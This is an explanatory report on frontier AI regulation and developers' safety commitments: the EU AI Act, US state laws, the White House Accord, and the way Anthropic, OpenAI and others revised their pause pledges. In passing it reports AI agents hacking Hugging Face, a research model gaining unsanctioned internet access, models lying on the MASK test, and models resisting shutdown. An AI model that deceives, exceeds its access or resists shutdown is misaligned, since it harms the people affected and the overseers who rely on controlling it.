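The AI Act's rules on frontier models were added during negotiation. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and had no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of all foundation models, including many models far behind the frontier. Its June 2023 position would have required these developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts.

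In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep such duties out of the Act. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish basic information about their models. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU might introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments argued that the risks came from how AI was used, not from the models themselves, and that untested rules would hold back European companies. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had made similar arguments.

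Their proposal failed on its most important point, because the deal of December 2023 made the duties binding and gave the Commission the power to fine developers. But the safety duties applied only to models with systemic risk, a much smaller group than the Parliament had wanted. At the time, the threshold of 10^25 operations probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini but no French or German model. The law kept the idea of codes in the form of the Code of Practice, but only as a supplement to its binding rules.

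The Code went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Google complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, including on outside testing, and the US government urged the EU to abandon the Code. The final version of July 2025 still required outside testing, except for similarly safe models and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

The list of risks that every developer must examine became shorter. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that making such assessments voluntary would be dangerous and undemocratic. The final Code requires developers to search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the fixed list. Potentially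 catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, stayed on the fixed list throughout.

### The liability law that the EU dropped

The EU did give up the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that could have affected frontier developers. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier for people and companies to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

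Suppose a hospital claimed that an AI agent deleted its patient records because the developer skipped a required safety check. Without a presumption of causation, the hospital would have to explain how the missing check led to the deletion, which is difficult when it cannot inspect the model. The presumption could have shifted that burden to the developer.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics suspected pressure from the United States, since Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris on the same day. But several EU governments had already doubted that the directive was necessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the withdrawal.

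Victims can still sue under national negligence law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a victim does not have to prove fault but must generally show that the product was defective. It compensates only individuals, so the patients might be able to use it, but the hospital could not. The withdrawal removed a likely source of lawsuits that would have given developers another reason to be careful, though it did not weaken any duty in the AI Act.

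### The Digital Omnibus and the call for a pause

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay major parts of the AI Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused to pause the Act, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect that August.

The companies later got part of what they wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

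The Omnibus changed very little for frontier models. It kept the four safety duties in Article 55 and their enforcement date. The Commission's proposal also sought to expand the AI Office's role by having it supervise many AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The Omnibus is therefore not evidence that the EU relaxed its rules on catastrophic risks.

### Illinois brought audits back

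Illinois went further than SB 53 on audits, so new laws have not always been weaker than earlier ones. SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. The public will also see more of the results. Under California's draft, developers would have sent only a summary to the Attorney General, and the public would have had no right to see it.

Illinois also followed New York by choosing the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. It could have matched California's 15 days and $1 million cap instead. These choices suggest that SB 53 has served partly as a base for other states to build on, and California's concession on audits lasted less than a year as the standard for the rest of the country.

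But Illinois's SB 315 restored only part of what earlier bills had contained. Its auditors will mostly check procedures, whereas SB 1047's would have examined compliance with the whole law, including the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. SB 315 also kept California's narrow definition of an incident and did not revive the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

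Audits may have been easier to bring back because they cost developers less than a release ban. A developer can pass an audit and still launch on schedule, whereas a ban could cost it months of sales while rivals move ahead. So far, the three states have agreed on rules that require developers to explain and document their decisions but let them decide whether to release a model.

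## Have developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

Developers have only partly kept their voluntary safety promises. By the end of 2024, companies that had made commitments to the White House could show public evidence of meeting about half of them. Some developers also missed deadlines for safety documents they had promised in Seoul. The rest of the record is hard to judge because many promises are vague and few companies explain how they carry them out.

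### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

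The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. It is unclear whether SB 53 and the AI Act count as such regulations.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

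### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard the developer will apply if it has. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how these parts work together.

Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to apply stricter safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

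In one test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It added classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It also tightened security around the model's weights, for example by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that stored them.

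Anthropic kept its promise in this case, and did so before the evidence was conclusive. But it had written the threshold, designed the test and judged the result itself. A less cautious developer could have decided from the same scores that the model was still below the threshold and released it with no new safeguards, and outsiders would have found it hard to prove that developer wrong.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

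Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them.

The Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

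1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

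Suppose the developer in the earlier example signed the Accord, and its staff ran the uplift study on an outdated version of the model. The internal team should notice the mistake, and if it didn't, the auditor might. The board committee should then make sure the study is repeated. But if the study was sound and found substantial uplift, none of the Accord's reported terms would clearly prevent the release. They call for problems to be fixed, but they set no capability threshold and don't specify when a company must withhold a model.

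The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan reports that the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check whether it is following the Accord |

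The White House statement announcing the dates, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The promise about the board is the weakest, because a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have kept it. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that misses a deadline under the Accord faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called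 the Accord only "a start". The Accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition from political theory under which a company is accountable only if others can observe its conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. The Accord would let an auditor and a board committee observe more of a company's conduct. The board could also punish managers, but it answers to the company's owners, and no public body has a role in enforcement. A company could change this by writing the Accord's promises into its safety framework, which California can enforce.

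### How well did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues did the fullest check so far, scoring all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned one point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase promised, and zero otherwise.

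For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and all the authors discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%, and no company could document everything it had promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed much later than the others.

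| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models internally and with outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI to address major social problems, and support education | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
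| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of these got full marks for having nothing to label. Without that commitment, the average across the other 26 indicators falls to about 47%.

Weight security was the weakest area. The study reports two different averages for it because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the results table gives Palantir full marks. Either way, most companies published no evidence of any of the three measures they had promised: storing weights securely, limiting staff access to them, and watching for insiders who might steal them. A thief who obtained the weights could remove a model's safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge.

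Several of the 16 companies scored zero but had little to protect, because they develop few models of their own. Meta also scored zero, but it gave away the weights of its main models at the time. The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are more worrying, because they had a great deal to protect and could each document only two of the three measures.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The later group had only two months less to act, and both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

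Scores seem to depend more on the kind of company than on when it signed. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74%. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but did not belong to the Forum, scored 37%, as low as several companies that signed later. Leading developers may do better because they have larger safety teams and publish more research, regardless of what they promised the government.

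### What public evidence can miss

A score of zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies agreed to publish what they had done only under the commitment on public reporting. A developer might have a programme to detect insider threats but keep it secret from potential thieves. It might also lack permission to reveal what it has told a government or another company. The average of 53% is therefore best read as the share of promises that companies publicly documented, and the share they kept may be higher.

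A full score does not prove that a company kept its promise either, because the researchers used only the companies' own documents. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company could control its score by choosing what to publish. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

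If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, anyone who scored the company using its public statements about its tests would have credited it with controls it did not have.

Companies can also misjudge their own compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues counted only information that was not already public, though they had other grounds for giving Meta the point for sharing with other companies. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

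Companies could solve part of this problem with little effort. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments and the steps it has taken to meet them. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it does not prove that the steps were sufficient. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require such a report, for example six months after a company signs.

### How good are the safety frameworks?

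The Seoul commitments led more developers to publish safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve of these frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to specify which capabilities would make them pause development. These gaps are serious because the Seoul commitments center on the idea of intolerable risk.

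The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers safety practice more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, but the grades below combine it with many others. The grades follow the American scale, from A (excellent) to F (fail).

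| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worse at assessing risk. The index identifies weaknesses in developers' if-then commitments. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the approval of senior executives. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The index also found that four developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

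These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that made no commitments and took no safety measures would get an F without breaking any promise. DeepSeek, for example, signed neither the 2023 nor the Seoul commitments.

The reviewers' views also affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, even though their customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but a company with open weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral was also one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, so it may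 have missed some credit for measures it had not made public.

### Broken promises

The clearest broken promises are missed deadlines for publishing documents, because anyone can check whether a company has published them. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, so it should have published a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai still had none in June 2026, and criticises the company for leaving safety strategy entirely to government guidance.

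The same index urges Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework. Mistral's case is less clear because it has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer may give its framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May without a public explanation and published the final framework on 20 August.

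On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But xAI did not publish a model card, a short report on a model and its safety tests, until 20 August, six weeks after the release.

### Promises too vague to test

Other late reports are harder to classify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, Google executive Tulsee Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published one because it considered the release "experimental", and that it had already tested the model's safety.

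In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks. The 2023 commitments call for reports on significant new public releases but set no deadline, so a report published three weeks or even three months after release does not clearly break them. California's SB 53 now requires the report by the time of release.

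OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was "not a frontier model". In July 2023, OpenAI had promised to publish reports on models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If the phrase means the frontier of July 2023, the promise probably covers GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company could release a powerful model just behind the best one without having to publish a report.

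The White House changed the wording for the companies that signed in September 2023. Their promise covers any model more powerful than the company's own best model. This wording is easier to apply, but it would still not cover a cheaper model that is almost as capable.

Some of the 2023 promises are so broad that it is hard to imagine how a company could break them. For example, the companies committed to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without saying how much progress would be enough. Wang and colleagues had to set their own minimum standard to score these promises. A critic with a stricter standard could accuse the same companies of failing.

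### Promises that are easy to keep

A company can also keep a precise promise without making anyone much safer. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments earned the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership required little of them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. That access gave officials a chance to find problems that the companies had missed.

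All 16 companies also reported on their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only seven documented internal tests for dangers, even though such tests can let a company fix a danger before the public is exposed to it.

An if-then commitment can be just as easy to keep if its threshold is too high. If the developer in the earlier example promised to hold back only a model that let complete beginners build a biological weapon without other help, it could release a model that greatly helped trained biologists build one and still keep its promise.

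The first deadlines under the Accord have the same weakness. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the contract covered only one model and let the auditor see only a few documents.

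## Have developers weakened their promises because of rivals?

Developers have weakened some promises at least partly because of rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 and named competition as a reason. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But rivalry was rarely the only reason for these changes, and in 2026 both companies also held back models or training at some disadvantage to themselves.

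### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI safety levels, each with the safeguards that models of a given capability would need. It said it would pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could build the safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

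Anthropic designed the pledge to withstand competition. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to ignore other companies' language models when measuring how much risk a model added, so that it could not use equally dangerous rivals as an excuse. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

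Suppose the developer in the earlier example had made this pledge, and its uplift study found that the model gave substantial help with biological weapons. The developer would have had to wait until its safeguards were ready, even if a rival was already selling a model that gave the same help.

Anthropic made its safeguards conditional on rivals' behavior before it dropped its commitment to pause. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

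Other early revisions had no obvious connection to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic began testing its models every six months instead of every three, because it found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one, and called that approach needlessly complex. These explanations come from Anthropic (2026) and the policy's change log.

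The revision of 14 May 2025 is more suspicious. Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. It argued that few employees could do this, so the change hardly affected the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The launch may well have influenced the timing of the revision, and rivals may have added to the pressure to launch, but Anthropic gave only technical reasons for the change.

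### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay is promised only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
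| If rivals' models are dangerous too | No excuse | Can help justify going ahead, with the approval of the board and an outside trust |
| Money | Plan finances to support a pause | No such promise |
| Future safeguards | Requirements to meet before training or release | Mostly public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| Public reporting | Evaluation results, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

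Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches those measures.

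Anthropic's policy no longer promises a pause when rivals are close behind and careless, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

The definition of "highly capable" limits the promise further. Anthropic will use the term for models that could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024. A model that helped people make biological weapons but could not speed up research this much would not trigger either delay. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4.

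Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models fall short of its own advice. It recommends that if a model could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, the developer should make theft or misuse unlikely, even by well-funded attackers. But for its own models, Anthropic promises only to extend its existing level of protection to more uses. In 2025, it expected a similar threshold to require a stricter safety level.

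The new policy also adds some useful checks. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and must admit when it considers the risks high, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy requires their review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on recent changes to the policy, which makes it harder for the company to weaken the rules unnoticed.

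Non-binding goals can also produce results. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal itself and was also the one that judged whether it had been met.

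### Why did Anthropic drop the pledge?

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's monitoring of company policies.

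Yet Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Because Anthropic changed the rule before that happened, the revision is not evidence that a rival forced it to release an unsafe model. The change suggests, though, that the prospect of falling behind can be enough to make a developer drop a promise.

**Some thresholds are hard to measure.** When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The ability to automate AI research was also hard to assess. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic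 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Uncertainty alone does not explain the change, because the old policy required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, as it did with Claude Opus 4. This has little downside when the safeguards are ready, but it could put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage when they are not and rivals keep releasing models.

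Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has described how the two problems combine. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His role in designing the policy makes his account valuable, but he was also defending the decision to change it.

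Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to require the same safeguards of all developers. It blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the lack of federal progress.

There is less evidence that the government pushed Anthropic to drop the pledge. The revision came during a dispute with the Defense Department, which Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. But the dispute was about military uses, not the pause pledge, and Anthropic did not give in. Hours after the department acted, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so the episode is better evidence that a rival can quickly step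 in when a company refuses.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on what rivals do, but it differs from a fear of losing sales. The policy's wording cannot show which motive mattered more, because a company with either motive would promise to pause only when its rivals were careful or far behind.

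The argument is also too convenient, since every leading developer can make it about the others. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field", which suggests that a pause by a leading company would probably slow it at least a little.

Critics disagree about how much to blame Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that withdrawing a commitment openly shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. His criticism applies better to some of the industry's lobbying than to Anthropic's overall record, since the company asked for SB 1047 to be weakened in 2024 but endorsed SB 53 a year later.

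### Anthropic's later revisions

On 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This wording commits Anthropic to very little, because any company can consider a pause and decide against it.

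A revision later that month was stricter. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of the company's decisions, demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

The changes of 8 July were mixed. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the full report to all regular staff, only to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive.

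Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which triggers its promises to delay. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors held the overall pace of progress steady. The company said it wanted the threshold to mark the point at which AI starts to improve itself at a rapidly increasing speed. The revision could make a promised delay start later, but Anthropic did not mention rivals as a reason for the change. The July version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

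### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added a clause about its competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI promised to meet four conditions first:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
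3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

Suppose a developer has a model capable of giving substantial help with biological weapons, with strict filters that also block some legitimate biologists. If a rival releases an equally capable model that almost never refuses, a clause like OpenAI's would allow the developer to consider loosening those filters.

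The third condition would be fairly easy to meet, because anyone who wanted the dangerous help could already get it from the rival. The fourth would still allow a developer to weaken its safeguards a lot, since almost any filter protects better than none. But a second source of dangerous help can still add risk, because it might reach more people and would remain available if the rival fixed or withdrew its model.

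The public acknowledgement condition is the most useful, because it would let customers and officials see what OpenAI had done and object. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. Anthropic's similar footnote of May 2025 also required public acknowledgement, but did not include a promise to stay more protective than the rival.

The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to respond to rivals, but not that it has used that freedom. OpenAI's stated reason was a change in the risk landscape, not the loss of customers. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause soon after its publication.

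Fortune also reports criticism of the same revision for making tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous capability, one of which covers biological and chemical weapons. Skipping a test saves time when developers are competing, but the clause on rivals does not explain this change, because it applies only after another developer has released a high-risk system.

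OpenAI's most recent changes made its rules stricter. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company planned a revision. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explained that the company had also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

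### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The July 2026 safety index criticised two other developers, Google DeepMind and Meta, for retreating from promises to pause. Axios reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

**Google DeepMind** published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In February 2025 it recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Like Anthropic a year later, it said that these safeguards protect society only if everyone uses them, and it did not say that it feared losing business.

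Google DeepMind also broadened its framework in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and saying more about models that might interfere with attempts to direct or shut them down.

A company can also apply its rules more loosely without changing their text. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, releasing it a week early could have helped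 Google compete, but there is no direct evidence that this was the motive.

**Meta** promised in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that Meta could not reduce. The threshold was whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A dangerous ability that a rival's model already offered might therefore not have counted, so the promise was vulnerable to competition from the start. The reviewers found that Meta later weakened its commitment, but their finding does not establish why.

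**xAI**, by contrast, strengthened its commitments on paper. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. In the August 2025 version, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 shows that xAI interpreted its rule narrowly when a product was ready, but xAI did not mention competitors.

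### When developers held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also limited their own work in ways that could have helped their rivals.

| | What the company held back | How long | Did an incident prompt it? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model with more safeguards | No, the company cited a leap in hacking ability | Lost sales |
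| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Two weeks | Probably the Hugging Face attack | Lost research time |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, a research model gained limited internet access | Lost research time |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Still in effect in early December | The company cited the pace of development | Not yet known |

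Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, because the policy had no threshold for hacking ability. The company had dropped its pause pledge less than two months earlier, so weakening a written promise did not immediately lead to less careful conduct.

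The restriction probably cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but its lead made waiting easier. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic also kept attracting customers' attention, because a warning that a model is too powerful to release is good advertising. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

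**OpenAI's pauses.** OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, a few weeks after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. When OpenAI resumed training, it cut its frontier training runs off from the live internet, and it now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It has not said how much either pause cost, though in August it called its tighter security costly.

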